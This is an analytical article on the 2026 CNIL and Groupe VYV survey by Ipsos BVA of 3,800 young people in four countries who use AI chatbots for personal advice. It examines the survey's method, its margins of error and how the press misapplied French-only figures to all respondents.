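# The 2026 CNIL and Groupe VYV survey of young Europeans who confide in AI chatbots

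## Who ordered the survey, and how was it carried out?

The French data protection authority, CNIL, and Groupe VYV, a French mutual health insurer, ordered the survey. In January 2026 the polling company Ipsos BVA questioned 3,800 people aged 11 to 25 in France, Germany, Sweden and Ireland about their mental health and their use of artificial intelligence (AI). CNIL and Groupe VYV released the results on 5 May 2026. The survey became known for the claim that nearly one in two young people in Europe had used AI chatbots to discuss intimate or personal matters, which opens Reuters' *Young Europeans turn to AI chatbots for emotional support, survey shows* (2026). The 48% behind that claim is the French result alone. A month later, the Council of Europe's *Evaluating the ethical and human rights implications of chatbots* (2026), an account of a meeting on young people's health, also mentioned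 the survey.

The main source for the survey's method is Ipsos BVA's *L'impact des usages de l'IA sur la santé mentale des jeunes Européens* (2026), a set of slides dated March 2026 on CNIL's website (hereafter "the published report"). CNIL's four-page infographic, *Les jeunes européens & l'IA conversationnelle* (2026), repeats the main results and adds a few others.

### The sponsors and their programme

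CNIL, short for Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés, enforces data protection law in France and can inspect and punish organisations that break it. Chatbots concern it because people type personal information into them. According to CNIL's *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026), it also became a fundamental-rights authority under the European Union's AI Act in 2025, responsible for raising alerts about high-risk AI systems and checking them. A speaker at a hearing in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, listed AI and the protection of the youngest among the three priorities of CNIL's plan for 2025 to 2028. The survey falls under both because it asked 11-year-olds about AI.

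CNIL describes Groupe VYV as the leading mutual group in French health and social protection. A mutual is an insurer owned by its members rather than by shareholders. Groupe VYV also works in care services and housing (*Impulsions 2030*, 2026), so young people's mental health matters to it both as an insurer and as a provider of care. The two sponsors had already published a booklet together that invites children to become guardians of their own digital lives (CNIL, 2023).

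CNIL and Groupe VYV's current joint programme is AI\*me, whose slogan is *Ensemble pour une IA de confiance* (roughly, "together for AI that people can trust"). CNIL says the programme aims to better understand the relationships young people build with AIs and how those relationships may affect their mental health. The two organisations used the survey again in an AI\*me booklet in November 2026.

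Neither sponsor sells a chatbot, but each has a mission that worrying results would support. At the end of the infographic, the sponsors conclude that the findings oblige health bodies and regulators to step up prevention and support, work that a health mutual and a regulator already do. This is a reason to look at which questions respondents had to answer and which of the answers the public can see, but not to doubt the percentages, which a professional polling company collected.

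Ipsos BVA, the polling company, belongs to Ipsos, which described itself as the third largest research group in the world in its *Enquête sur la santé mentale des Français* (2025). Ipsos BVA prepared the report under ISO 20252, the international standard for market, opinion and social research, and Etienne Mercier, who heads its health department, reviewed it. The standard governs how a company runs and documents a survey. A survey that follows it can still have respondents who differ from the population in some way that nobody measured.

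### Which chatbots the questions covered

Ipsos BVA asked about "AI tools" and gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot as examples in brackets. These products, from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft respectively, are general-purpose chatbots. They converse on any subject, so a pupil may use the same one for a history essay and for advice about a break-up. Companion chatbots, such as Replika, are a different kind of product. Companies design and sell them to act as a friend, a partner or a fictional character.

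General-purpose chatbots can pose risks, as companion chatbots can. Ludwig Franke Föyen, a psychologist and digital health researcher at the Karolinska Institutet in Stockholm, told Reuters that companies design general-purpose systems for engagement too, and that their goals may not match the needs of mental healthcare. Still, asking ChatGPT how to make up with a sister is rather different from setting up an artificial girlfriend, and a survey should distinguish between them.

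The survey cannot separate users of companion chatbots from users of general-purpose ones. Its list of examples ends in "etc.", so a respondent who uses only a companion chatbot could truthfully answer yes, and none of the published questions asks which tool people have in mind. The results probably concern mostly general-purpose chatbots, with an unknown number of companion chatbot users mixed in.

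### How Ipsos BVA found its respondents

Ipsos BVA ran the survey online from 9 to 26 January 2026. It built a separate quota sample in each country from Ipsos's access panel, a standing pool of people who have agreed to answer online surveys. The table gives the design, and its last column is a calculation explained further down.

| Country | Respondents | Quotas in addition to gender, age and region | Approximate margin of error |
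|---|---|---|---|
| France | 1,000 | Size of town; occupation of the household's reference person | 3.1 points |
| Germany | 1,000 | Size of town | 3.1 points |
| Sweden | 1,000 | Size of town | 3.1 points |
| Ireland | 800 | None according to Ipsos BVA; size of town according to CNIL | 3.5 points |

The disagreement about Ireland is minor and probably due to a slip in the infographic, which lists the quotas that applied "in the 4 countries", then says that town-size quotas also applied in France, Germany, Ireland and Sweden. Those are the same four countries, so it is odd to name them separately.

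In rough outline, a company using quota sampling first looks up what share of the population belongs to each group, such as the share of French people between 11 and 25 who are girls, are 13 or 14, or live in Brittany. It turns those shares into target numbers for a sample of 1,000. Then it invites panel members, and once it has enough boys, or enough Bretons, it turns further ones away. The finished sample has the same mix as the population on every characteristic with a quota. Ipsos BVA calls its four samples representative, and the quotas make them so in this sense.

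The quotas don't ensure that the people in each category are typical of it. For example, the 16-year-old girls from large towns who are on the panel, or within reach of it, may differ from other such girls in ways that affect the results. Panel members often answer for a reward. When the polling company OpinionWay questioned 2,008 French people aged 16 to 25 online for its *Baromètre de l'éducation 2025* (2025), it gave panel members incentives or let them donate to a charity instead. Ipsos BVA mentions no reward in its published report. People who fill in web questionnaires in their spare time are online and comfortable with screens, and it seems plausible that they are also more willing than average to try a chatbot. If so, the survey overstates AI use. But it could also understate it, since young people in the worst distress may not answer surveys at all, and some of them may be confiding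 in a chatbot every night. None of the quotas covers mental health or time spent online, so the data can't show which effect is larger.

The quotas also differed between countries. Ipsos BVA controlled for the occupation of the household's reference person, the usual French stand-in for social class, only in France. The German, Swedish and Irish samples could contain too many or too few children of graduates, with no quota to correct this. So a gap between France and Germany might reflect a real national difference, or partly a difference in who answered.

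### Children, parents and candour

An 11-year-old is harder to recruit than a 22-year-old student, and Ipsos BVA does not explain in the published report how it reached the children. The method page of an earlier survey from the same panel, *Baromètre du moral des adolescents de Notre avenir à tous* (2025), does not explain this either. Ipsos questioned 1,000 French 11- to 15-year-olds for that survey and included the parent's occupation in its quotas. Survey firms commonly recruit children through a parent who belongs to the panel. The parent receives the invitation, agrees, and passes the questionnaire to the child. OPEN (2026), a French association concerned with parenting and digital education, instead includes parents' consent in the questionnaire of its own youth survey.

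If a parent opened the questionnaire, they may have stayed in the room or looked at the answers afterwards. A child of 12 would then have good reason to hide the truth when asked whether it is easy to talk to their parents about their problems, or whether they ask a chatbot for advice when they feel sad. Respondents in their twenties most likely answered alone. Any measure that rises with age in this survey, whether anxiety or personal use (using an AI tool for advice on intimate or personal matters), could therefore rise partly because older respondents had more privacy. Nobody can say how large the effect is without knowing who was in the room.

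On the other hand, people tend to admit more in an online questionnaire than to an interviewer, because nobody hears their answers. The method therefore suits the subject well for respondents who have a phone and some privacy.

There is a little evidence on whether young panel members refuse to answer such questions. In the 2025 barometer, Ipsos let 11- to 15-year-olds decline to answer any anxiety item, and no more than 2% did so on each one. That is mildly reassuring, though a child who is hiding something may find it less conspicuous to answer "never" than to refuse. Ipsos BVA's published report on the 2026 survey shows no option to decline.

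The order of the questions may also have influenced the answers. Going by the question numbers on the slides, respondents first rated how they had been feeling, then answered the GAD-7, a seven-question screening test for generalised anxiety disorder, and only then said with whom they find it easy to discuss their problems. Someone who has just reported worry or irritability "nearly every day" may judge how easy it is to talk to friends or parents differently from someone asked that question first.

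### Margins of error

Ipsos BVA notes in the published report that the results are subject to margins of error, as in any quantitative survey, and gives no figures. One can work them out as if the samples were random. For a percentage *p* (written as a fraction) in a random sample of *n* people, the usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

If a company repeatedly drew random samples of that size, about 95 in 100 would give a result within that distance of the true value. The margin is widest when the result is 50%. For 1,000 people, it is then 1.96 × √(0.25 / 1,000), or 0.031, which is about 3 percentage points. Ipsos printed the same margin at the back of its 2025 survey of 1,000 French adults, where an observed 50% has a range of 46.9% to 53.1% and an observed 10% has a range of 8.1% to 11.9%.

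Many of the most striking results rest on fewer people. The base of a percentage (the group of respondents of whom it is a share) shrinks as the questions become more specific:

- 859 French respondents use AI tools at all, and Ipsos BVA put some questions only to them. The margin is about 3.3 points.
- 475 reported personal use. These personal users alone answered the questions about why they turn to AI and what it is to them, and the margin there is about 4.5 points.
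- A French two-year age group, such as the 13- and 14-year-olds, has a margin of 8 to 9 points. Ipsos BVA prints no headcounts for these groups. The estimate assumes that 1,000 people spread evenly over 15 years of age, which gives about 133 per group.

Outside readers have no good way to estimate the margin of error for some groups, such as respondents who currently see a psychologist or psychiatrist, because the published report doesn't give the size of these groups and age doesn't help in guessing it.

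A difference between two figures is less certain than either figure alone, because both can be off. Between two national samples of 1,000, a gap has to exceed roughly 4.4 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Ipsos BVA's slides use colour to mark foreign results that differ significantly from the French one, though the published report does not name the test. Between two French age groups, the threshold is about 12 points. The share of French respondents who find it easy to talk to a psychologist about their problems is 30% at 15 to 16, 45% at 17 to 18 and 33% at 19 to 20. The higher figure at 17 to 18 may not reflect a real difference, because the slide covers seven age groups and eight kinds of confidant, and among that many comparisons a few jumps of this size will turn up by chance.

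These margins are only a guide for a panel sample. The formula assumes random selection, in which every young person in France had a known probability of being chosen. These respondents had joined a panel, or had a parent who did, and then accepted an invitation. Their probabilities of taking part are unknown, and for most young people the probability was zero. The formula accounts for random variation but not for lasting differences between people on the panel and people off it, and a larger sample doesn't reduce the error from those differences. If panel members are keener on chatbots than their classmates, a sample of 100,000 would produce the same wrong answer as a sample of 1,000, with a misleadingly small margin. It is safer to treat 3 points as the minimum uncertainty in a national figure.

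### What is missing from the published report

The slides on CNIL's website are probably an extract from a longer version. There are only 38 of them, but their numbers run up to 85. Slide 28 is followed by slide 34, for example, and slide 66 by the closing slide with the contact details, numbered 85. The questions are numbered from 1 to 26, but eleven never appear (4, 5, 6, 9, 11, 14 to 17, 21 and 23), and question 8 appears only as "8bis". However, some of the missing slides may have been blank or discarded drafts, and Ipsos BVA may have dropped some questions before the fieldwork.

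The infographic supports this. The sponsors label it as extracts from the study, and CNIL includes results in it that have no slide of their own in the published report. One is that three in five French users have been using conversational AI for more than a year. Another compares how many young people in each of the four countries know what happens to the information they give to AI tools, while the published report has only French figures for that question. So Ipsos BVA evidently holds results for the other three countries that are not on the slides.

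Only four of the 15 questions visible in the published report have results for all four countries: the anxiety test, whom respondents find it easy to talk to, whether they use AI tools, and what they use them for. The other eleven have results only for France. They include nearly all the questions about attitudes, such as why people confide in AI, whether they regard it as a friend or a therapist, how far they trust it with a secret, and how they would feel if it disappeared. Most claims about how young Europeans see AI therefore rest on answers from either 1,000 or 475 French respondents.

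Neither the slides nor the infographic includes the questionnaire or the full tables of results. Polling companies do publish such material. *Intentions de vote européennes* (Ipsos, 2024), an election poll of 1,165 people aged 18 to 29, states in its technical notice that it presents the questionnaire in full. French law requires a technical notice for election polls, but not for a survey about chatbots and mental health. With the questionnaire, an outsider could check what respondents read just before each question and whether the wording matched across four languages. The tables would show how many people each percentage is based on and supply most of the missing German, Swedish and Irish answers.

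## Do half of young Europeans confide in chatbots?

Across the four countries, more than half of respondents reported personal use. France had the lowest share, at 48%, which Reuters reported as "nearly one in two". Ipsos BVA found 63% in Germany, 62% in Ireland and 54% in Sweden. These differences from France are unlikely to be due to chance. Even the smallest, Sweden's 6 points, exceeds the roughly 4.4 points needed for a statistically significant difference between two samples of 1,000.

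The 48% comes from questions about getting advice, so it is harder to say how many of these people confide in a chatbot in the ordinary sense.

### A figure for all four countries

Ipsos BVA gives no pooled figure (one percentage for all 3,800 respondents) in its published report, but the national results are enough to calculate one. The first step is to turn each percentage back into people:

- France: 48% of 1,000 is 480
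- Germany: 63% of 1,000 is 630
- Sweden: 54% of 1,000 is 540
- Ireland: 62% of 800 is 496

That makes 2,146 people out of 3,800, or 56.5%. The actual French count was 475, not the 480 implied by the rounded figure of 48%, which lowers the total to 2,141 and the share to 56.3%. Rounding in the other three countries could move the share by a few tenths of a point either way, so the data only support "about 56%". The formula for random samples gives a margin of error of 1.6 points, so 48% is well outside the range.

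A pooled figure of this kind counts every respondent equally. The 800 Irish respondents therefore have almost as much influence on it as the 1,000 Germans, although Germany has more than ten times as many young people. To describe the young people of the four countries taken together, each national result should count in proportion to the population behind it. Ipsos BVA gives no population counts, but rough ones will do: about 12 million people aged 11 to 25 in France, about the same number in Germany, 2 million in Sweden and 1 million in Ireland. The weighted figure is then

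(12 × 48 + 12 × 63 + 2 × 54 + 1 × 62) / 27 = 55.6

Weighting by population hardly changes the result. France and Germany have almost nine tenths of the young people, in equal parts, so the weighted figure is close to the midpoint between France's 48% and Germany's 63%. Errors in the population estimates wouldn't change it much either. If Germany had 15 million young people instead of 12 million, the figure would be 56.4%, and if France had 15 million, it would be 54.9%. The figure would fall to 50% only if about 85% of the young people in the four countries were French.

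Slightly fewer young people use AI in France than in the other countries, but the difference is too small to explain the lower French figure for personal use. In France 86% use AI tools, against 87% in Sweden, 89% in Ireland and 92% in Germany. Dividing personal use by overall use gives the share of AI users who turn to it for personal advice, and most of the gap remains: 55% in France, 62% in Sweden, 68% in Germany and 70% in Ireland. Part of the gap may reflect who answered, since only the French sample had a quota for the household's occupation.

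Ipsos BVA surveyed four countries, none of them in southern or eastern Europe, so even a correct pooled figure would not describe "young people in Europe". The results for those four countries differ by up to 15 points, and the data give no basis for estimating the figure for Italy or Poland.

### Reuters' figures and the survey's

Most of the Reuters story contains the same confusion between France and the whole sample. The table compares the Reuters figures with the national results and with pooled figures calculated as above. All numbers are percentages.

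| Subject | Reuters, for all respondents | France | Germany | Sweden | Ireland | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have used AI for intimate or personal matters | "nearly one in two" | 48 | 63 | 54 | 62 | 56 |
| Find it easy to talk to AI | 51 | 51 | 57 | 56 | 57 | 55 |
| … to a health professional | 49 | 49 | 43 | 50 | 46 | 47 |
| … to a psychologist | 37 | 37 | 32 | 38 | 35 | 36 |
| … to friends | 68 | 68 | 63 | 65 | 64 | 65 |
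| … to parents | 61 | 61 | 55 | 61 | 60 | 59 |
| Suspected anxiety disorder | about 28 | 28 | 30 | 34 | 33 | 31 |
| Use AI tools | around 90 | 86 | 92 | 87 | 89 | 88 |

Every exact percentage in the Reuters story matches the French column. Reuters introduced the 51% with the words "Of the 3,800 people surveyed", which wrongly applies a French figure to the whole sample. The statement that around 90% had used AI fits all four countries, though it may also have come from the French results, since the title of Ipsos BVA's slide on the subject includes "nearly 9 in 10 French people".

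The mistake made the findings look less striking than they were. Reuters contrasted the 51% who find it easy to talk to a chatbot with "only" 49% for healthcare professionals, a 2-point difference that could easily be due to chance. The difference was 14 points in Germany and 11 in Ireland. German respondents were also about as likely to find it easy to talk to AI (57%) as to their parents (55%), whereas in France parents were 10 points ahead.

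Two other sentences in the Reuters story are inexact. Reuters wrote that respondents found it easy to discuss "mental health and personal issues" with a chatbot. Ipsos BVA had asked whether they found it easy to talk about "your problems", which for a 12-year-old might mean a bad mark or a quarrel at school. Reuters also wrote that many of the 90% who had used AI cited its constant availability and non-judgmental nature, but those reasons come only from the 475 French personal users.

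The confusion probably comes from the layout of the slides. The slide about personal use shows the French 48% as the main figure and the other three countries in a smaller panel. The line underneath gives the base as all young people, "n=3800". That is correct for the four countries together, but a reader who combines it with the main figure gets 48% of 3,800 people. The four-country slides on anxiety and on whom respondents find it easy to talk to have the same layout. The slide on personal use also has a subtitle saying that nearly half of young people use AI for intimate subjects, without stating their nationality.

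Reuters seems not to have corrected the story by its journalists Barbier and Marchandon. The version in Insurance Journal, a trade publication, still had all the same figures on 26 May, three weeks after publication, with no notice of a change. The version in the Marianas Variety, a newspaper in the Northern Mariana Islands, opened with the same figures on 20 June. This is only weak evidence about Reuters' own text, since newspapers don't always update agency stories when the agency does.

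Other outlets then built on the figures. The Next Web's *Half of young Europeans turn to AI to talk about intimate matters*, an essay on the causes of the trend, repeats them and adds new errors. It concludes that 51% of young Europeans have decided it is easier to talk to a machine than to human professionals. The 51% covers only French respondents, and it is the share who find it *easy* to talk to AI, not easier than talking to a professional. Respondents rated each possible confidant separately, and many may have found both AI and their doctor easy to talk to. Health professionals were rated easy to talk to by 49%, and from these two figures alone, the share who find AI easy and a health professional not easy could be anything from 2% to 51%. The essay also calls the 51% for chatbots "comparable" to the 68% for friends and "substantially easier" than the 49% for health professionals, although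 the first gap is 17 points and the second is 2.

The Next Web also compares the survey with an American one, which found that one in eight adolescents and young adults used chatbots for mental health advice, and calls the European rate an order of magnitude higher. The European rate of 48% is about four times the American 12.5%, and the two surveys asked about different things.

### What counts as personal use

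No question in the published report asks respondents whether they confide in AI, yes or no. Ipsos BVA gave them a list of 16 things one can do with AI tools and asked, for each, whether they ever did it. Most of the list concerns schoolwork, jobs and leisure. Ipsos BVA grouped four of the items under the heading "use of AI for intimate and personal reasons":

| Respondents who use AI to get advice … (%) | France | Germany | Sweden | Ireland |
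|---|---|---|---|---|
| when they are stressed | 35 | 44 | 39 | 45 |
| when they have problems with people close to them | 33 | 45 | 36 | 43 |
| when they feel sad, angry or "not well in their head" | 32 | 42 | 35 | 43 |
| on handling conflicts, such as arguments, bullying or online insults | 26 | 41 | 33 | 38 |
| Personal use | 48 | 63 | 54 | 62 |

Ipsos BVA does not explain how it got 48% from these four items, but the figure is almost certainly the share who said yes to at least one of them. The slide with the 48% cites the same question as its source, and the total is higher than any of the four items, as it must be if different people said yes to different ones. The arithmetic also fits, since the four French percentages add up to 126, and dividing that by 48 gives 2.6. On this reading, the average French personal user said yes to between two and three of the four items. The same calculation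 gives 2.6 for Sweden and 2.7 for Germany and Ireland, so Ipsos BVA evidently calculated the total the same way in each country.

An average of 2.6 suggests that most personal users did more than try a chatbot once for a single purpose, but one yes is enough to count as a personal user. The group therefore includes both a student who asked ChatGPT for a breathing exercise before an exam and a girl who tells it every night about being bullied.

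Confiding in someone normally means telling them something private and trusting them with it. People often do this when they ask for advice, since it is difficult to get useful advice about a boyfriend, for example, without describing what he did. But they can also ask how to calm down, or how to answer an insult online, without revealing more than they would to a search engine. The four items cover both kinds of request, and none of them mentions secrets, trust or telling the chatbot anything.

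Successive descriptions of the 48% figure used stronger wording than the survey question. Respondents said they used AI to get advice. The slide's title described this as using AI tools "to talk about intimate and personal subjects", and the notes to later slides described it as using AI to solve personal or intimate problems. In November 2026, CNIL wrote that nearly one young person in two "confides in" an AI (*se confie*). Each change is small, and each description is true of some personal users, but the 48% doesn't show how many.

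A later question comes closer to measuring confiding. When Ipsos BVA asked the 475 French personal users for their reasons, 35% ticked "to talk about things you don't tell anyone". That is about 166 people, or 17% of all the French respondents, which is about a third of the headline figure. It probably underestimates how many confide, because people can tell a secret to both a chatbot and a friend, and because respondents had to tick only the reasons that best explained their use. But it is a sensible minimum for confiding in the strict sense.

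The four items also miss some intimate conversations. Someone could ask a chatbot about sex, a worrying symptom or whether they might be gay, and still truthfully say no to all four if they weren't stressed, sad or in conflict with anyone at the time. The total doesn't appear to include the 37% of French respondents who use AI "simply to chat and have fun", because Ipsos BVA placed that answer in a different group of uses, though such conversations can turn personal.

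### How often they do it

Later in the survey, Ipsos BVA asked the 859 French AI users how often they use AI for school or work, for leisure, and "to talk to it about your personal or intimate life, ask for advice". For the last of these, 16% said at least once a day, 17% a few times a week, 21% once or a few times a month, 12% less often, and 34% never.

These are percentages of AI users. Multiplying them by 0.859 gives shares of all young people in France, because 141 of the 1,000 respondents don't use AI tools at all. The 16% who talk to AI about their personal lives every day become about 14%, and the 33% who do so at least weekly about 28%. Ipsos BVA skipped this step in the title of its slide, where it wrote that nearly a third of young French people do this every week, although the correct share is closer to a quarter.

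Roughly one young French person in seven talks to a chatbot about personal matters every day, and more than seven in ten do so less than once a week or never. The daily users matter most to people who worry about dependence. Even if all of the roughly 137 daily users in the sample are among the 475 personal users, they make up about 29% of that group.

AI users have personal conversations with it about as often as they use it for leisure, such as planning an outing, which 17% do daily and 36% weekly. But 34% never use it for personal matters, compared with 18% who never use it for leisure. Use for school and work is much more common, at 27% daily and 58% weekly.

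The frequency question also implies a higher total. In that question, 34% of AI users said they never talk to AI about their personal lives, which leaves 66% who do so at least occasionally. That is 567 people, or 57% of all French respondents, compared with 475 people, or 48%, from the list of uses. The same 1,000 people answered both questions, so the 9-point difference must come from the questions themselves rather than from sampling error.

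There are several possible explanations. The frequency question ends with "ask for advice", and some respondents may have read this as advice about anything, such as which phone to buy. Someone who did this once last spring might also say no when asked whether they ever do it, but choose "less often" on a scale that offers it. There is some support for this in the figures, since leaving out the "less often" group leaves 54% of AI users, or 46% of all French respondents, which is close to 48%. The two groups can't match exactly, though, because Ipsos BVA reports separate answers from "occasional" users among the 475. Some people who rarely do it must therefore have said yes to one of the four items, and some who do it every month must have said no to all of them. The frequency question may also have picked up conversations about sex, health or identity that the four items miss.

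We can't choose between these explanations without the full tables. But the 48% figure clearly depends on how the question is asked, so a better sample alone wouldn't settle it. A little under half of young French people say they use AI for personal matters when asked in one reasonable way, and a clear majority do when asked in another. Ipsos BVA published the frequency answers only for France. If the other countries show the same pattern, their totals would also be higher than 63%, 62% and 54%.

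### Age and sex

The published report breaks down personal use by age only for France. The last column of the table is personal use divided by overall use, which gives the share of AI users in each age group who use it for personal advice.

| Age | Use AI tools (%) | Personal use (%) | Personal users as a share of AI users (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11–12 | 66 | 35 | 53 |
| 13–14 | 82 | 40 | 49 |
| 15–16 | 92 | 38 | 41 |
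| 17–18 | 94 | 56 | 60 |
| 19–20 | 93 | 54 | 58 |
| 21–22 | 89 | 51 | 57 |
| 23–25 | 88 | 61 | 69 |

Personal use rises from 35% among the youngest to 61% among the oldest. It stays between 35% and 40% up to age 16, jumps by 18 points at 17 to 18, and then remains above 50%. With about 133 people in each two-year group, differences of less than 12 points may be due to chance, so the smaller changes before and after the jump mean little. The jump exceeds that threshold, but it could be partly explained by less privacy for younger respondents, if 15-year-olds answered with a parent nearby and 18-year-olds did not.

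Personal use is low among 11- and 12-year-olds partly because a third of them don't use AI at all. Among those who do, about half ask it for personal advice (last column), which is no lower than among AI users aged 13 to 16. The apparent dip at 15 to 16 could be chance, because the groups are small. These figures give no sign that children begin with homework and turn to personal matters only years later.

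The "young people" in the headlines include both schoolchildren and 25-year-olds with jobs, so the headline figure does not describe teenagers alone. If we assume equal numbers at each age and give 17-year-olds the rate of their age group, the table gives estimates of personal use of about 40% among those aged 11 to 17 and about 56% among those aged 18 to 25. The 40% may be slightly too high, since the rate for 17-year-olds is probably a little below that of the 18-year-olds in their group. Ipsos BVA's figures by occupation show a similar rise: 37% among pupils in primary school and *collège* (lower secondary school), 46% in *lycée* (upper secondary), 55% among students and 61% among those in work.

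Personal use is about as common among boys and young men (49%) as among girls and young women (47%). With about 500 respondents in each group, the 2-point gap is well within the margin of error. Personal use is somewhat higher, at 55%, among those who have used AI for more than six months. People may turn to chatbots for personal matters as they gain experience with them, or those who like chatbots may have started earlier and use them for more things.

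### The 64% who see a "life adviser"

The other widely repeated number from the survey is that 64% regard AI as a life adviser. Ipsos BVA asked only the 475 French personal users this question, and says so in the slide's title. The 64% amounts to 304 people, or about 30% of all French respondents. Similarly, the 61% who see AI as a confidant are about 29% of all French respondents.

The 30% figure is a minimum, because nobody asked the other 525 respondents, and some of them might have agreed. For example, a pupil who uses AI only for ideas about what to study could reasonably call it a life adviser. But the survey does not support the claim that most young people in France see AI this way.

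The sponsors made that claim themselves. In a headline in their infographic, Ipsos BVA's *Les jeunes européens & l'IA conversationnelle* (2026), they write that 64% "of young French people" consider AI a life adviser. According to a note on the same page, the 64% is a share of the 475 respondents who use AI for personal advice. The page also mixes bases in a list of the benefits that young people see in AI. Most of its percentages are shares of all 1,000 French respondents, but the 36% who feel listened to without judgement are a share of the 475 personal users, taken from a different question about reasons for use.

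Reuters was more careful here than the infographic, but its wording was still too broad. It wrote that more than three in five "users" described AI as a life adviser or confidant. The paragraph opens with the 90% who had used AI, so most readers will take "users" to mean everyone in that group.

The French technology site Next left out the base altogether. Its headline, as reproduced in a link on PulseAugur's *French youth increasingly rely on AI for mental health advice*, states that two thirds of young people in France consider AI a life adviser. That is more than double the share the survey supports, a much larger error than Reuters' "nearly one in two" for a figure of about 56%. The PulseAugur page itself is a summary by Google's Gemini of a single social media post, which said that one young person in six entrusts their mental health to AI. The summary presents this as the result of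 "a recent survey" of young people in France. The one in six may come from the 16% of French AI users who talk to AI about their personal lives every day.

CNIL corrected most of this on 18 November 2026, when it announced the booklet based on the survey. It attributed the 48% to people aged 11 to 25 in France, and described the 64% as a share of those who ask AI for personal advice. But in the introduction to the same announcement, CNIL still wrote that nearly one in two young people confide in an AI, without naming a country, and mentioned a "European survey" in the same sentence.

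## Why do they turn to a chatbot, and what is it to them?

Young people in France find it about as easy to talk to AI about their problems as to a doctor or a sibling, but harder than talking to friends or parents. Among those who ask AI for personal advice, the most common reason given is that it is always available. Many of them see it at least partly as an adviser or a friend, but few think they would be lonelier if it disappeared.

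### Whom they find it easy to talk to

Ipsos BVA asked all respondents how easy they find it to talk about their problems with each of eight kinds of confidant. The table combines the answers "very easy" and "fairly easy".

| Easy to talk to about problems (%) | France | Germany | Sweden | Ireland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friends | 68 | 63 | 65 | 64 |
| Parents | 61 | 55 | 61 | 60 |
| AI tools | 51 | 57 | 56 | 57 |
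| A health professional, such as a family doctor | 49 | 43 | 50 | 46 |
| Brothers and sisters | 48 | 44 | 51 | 48 |
| Other adults they trust | 48 | 40 | 52 | 51 |
| A psychologist | 37 | 32 | 38 | 35 |
| Teachers | 27 | 24 | 33 | 34 |

AI comes third in France, Sweden and Ireland, and is about level with parents in Germany. German respondents rate AI higher than French respondents do, and they rate every human confidant lower.

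In France, AI ranks third overall because of how girls and young women answered. Among them, 53% find it easy to talk to AI and only 42% find it easy to talk to a health professional, so AI comes right after friends and parents. Boys and young men rate AI about the same, at 50%, but it ranks sixth because 56% of them find it easy to talk to a health professional, and siblings and other trusted adults are a point ahead of AI.

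Young people who find AI easy to talk to don't necessarily prefer it or actually talk to it. Among French 11- and 12-year-olds, 49% find it easy to talk to AI about their problems, but only 35% reported personal use, so at least 14% of the age group rated a kind of conversation they had not reported having. Among 23- to 25-year-olds, more reported personal use (61%) than find such conversations easy (51%).

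The figure for psychologists is even harder to interpret, because many respondents have probably never met one and the slide shows no separate answer for them. Among French respondents who currently see a psychologist or psychiatrist, 74% find it easy to talk to a psychologist, twice the overall share. This may be partly because people who find it hard stop going, but unfamiliarity probably explains much of the low overall figure.

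Whether AI ranks above psychologists also depends on the question. In a student mental health barometer by the French business school IÉSEG (2025), 58% of 2,000 students said they turn, or would turn, to AI for help, and 60% said the same of psychologists. Among the students in the 2026 survey, 52% find AI easy to talk to, compared with 38% for a psychologist. The samples differ, but the comparison suggests that a fair number of students would go to a psychologist without expecting it to be easy.

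The order of confidants is different again when young people describe their actual conversations. In *Facilitators and Barriers of Adolescent Self‐Disclosure Across Different Confidants*, 15- to 21-year-olds said they talk most to their parents, especially their mothers, about personal topics such as school, health and their bodies. They hardly mentioned teachers or other familiar adults. In the French survey, friends are ahead of parents from age 15, and 48% find it easy to talk to other adults they trust. An earlier, larger study by Elsharnouby and Dost-Gözkan put best friends first, so the order varies between studies even for human confidants.

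### How the order changes with age

| Age (France) | Parents (%) | Friends (%) | Health professional (%) | AI tools (%) | AI's place among the eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11–12 | 85 | 81 | 56 | 49 | 6th |
| 13–14 | 75 | 75 | 51 | 51 | joint 5th |
| 15–16 | 74 | 79 | 48 | 52 | 5th |
| 17–18 | 56 | 66 | 47 | 53 | joint 3rd |
| 19–20 | 48 | 65 | 41 | 52 | 2nd |
| 21–22 | 38 | 51 | 45 | 51 | joint 1st |
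| 23–25 | 42 | 57 | 54 | 51 | 3rd |

The share who find it easy to talk to their parents falls from 85% among 11- and 12-year-olds to 38% among 21- and 22-year-olds. For friends, it falls from 81% to 51%. For AI, it stays between 49% and 53%, a variation well within the margin of error for groups of this size. AI rises from sixth place to joint first only because the shares for other people fall. Among respondents who work, slightly more find it easy to talk to AI (53%) than to friends (49%) or parents (48%).

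If younger respondents had less privacy, that may explain part of the decline for parents, but it doesn't explain the 30-point decline for friends. A plausible reason is that many people in their early twenties have moved away from their families and school friends, and have problems that are harder to discuss than a bad mark.

In the title of this part of its slides, Ipsos BVA says the ranking of whom young people find easiest to talk to "is changing" (*évolue*). One survey can't show that, because the published report contains no earlier results for comparison and the age groups are different people questioned in the same month. We can't tell from it whether today's 12-year-olds will find their parents difficult to talk to in ten years.

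### The reasons that personal users chose

Ipsos BVA asked the 475 French personal users to tick, from a list of ten, all the reasons that best explain why they ask AI for advice on personal or intimate subjects. They ticked 3.2 on average. The last three columns split the answers by how often people use AI for personal matters.

| Reason (%) | All personal users | Daily | Weekly or monthly | Occasional |
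|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is always available to answer | 51 | 51 | 52 | 46 |
| It is easier than talking to a real person | 40 | 42 | 43 | 36 |
| For amusement | 38 | 40 | 36 | 38 |
| To feel listened to without judgement | 36 | 50 | 36 | 25 |
| To talk about things they don't tell anyone | 35 | 44 | 39 | 28 |
| To compare its advice with that of people close to them | 30 | 31 | 28 | 33 |
| To understand their emotions | 28 | 39 | 23 | 29 |
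| To feel good or calm down | 28 | 38 | 27 | 24 |
| Seeing a psychologist costs too much | 19 | 29 | 19 | 10 |
| They don't dare see a psychologist | 16 | 23 | 13 | 16 |

Availability is the clear leader. The next four reasons are too close together to rank, given a margin of error of about 4.5 points.

Daily users mention availability hardly more often than occasional users, but they are much more likely to mention being listened to without judgement (50% against 25%) and the cost of a psychologist (29% against 10%). At most about 137 of the 475 can be daily users, so a gap of less than roughly 12 points between the two groups could be due to chance, but these two gaps are well above that. Availability seems to attract all kinds of users, while daily users seem to be looking more often for something they lack elsewhere. However, the figures would look the same if people first got into the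 habit and then found reasons for it.

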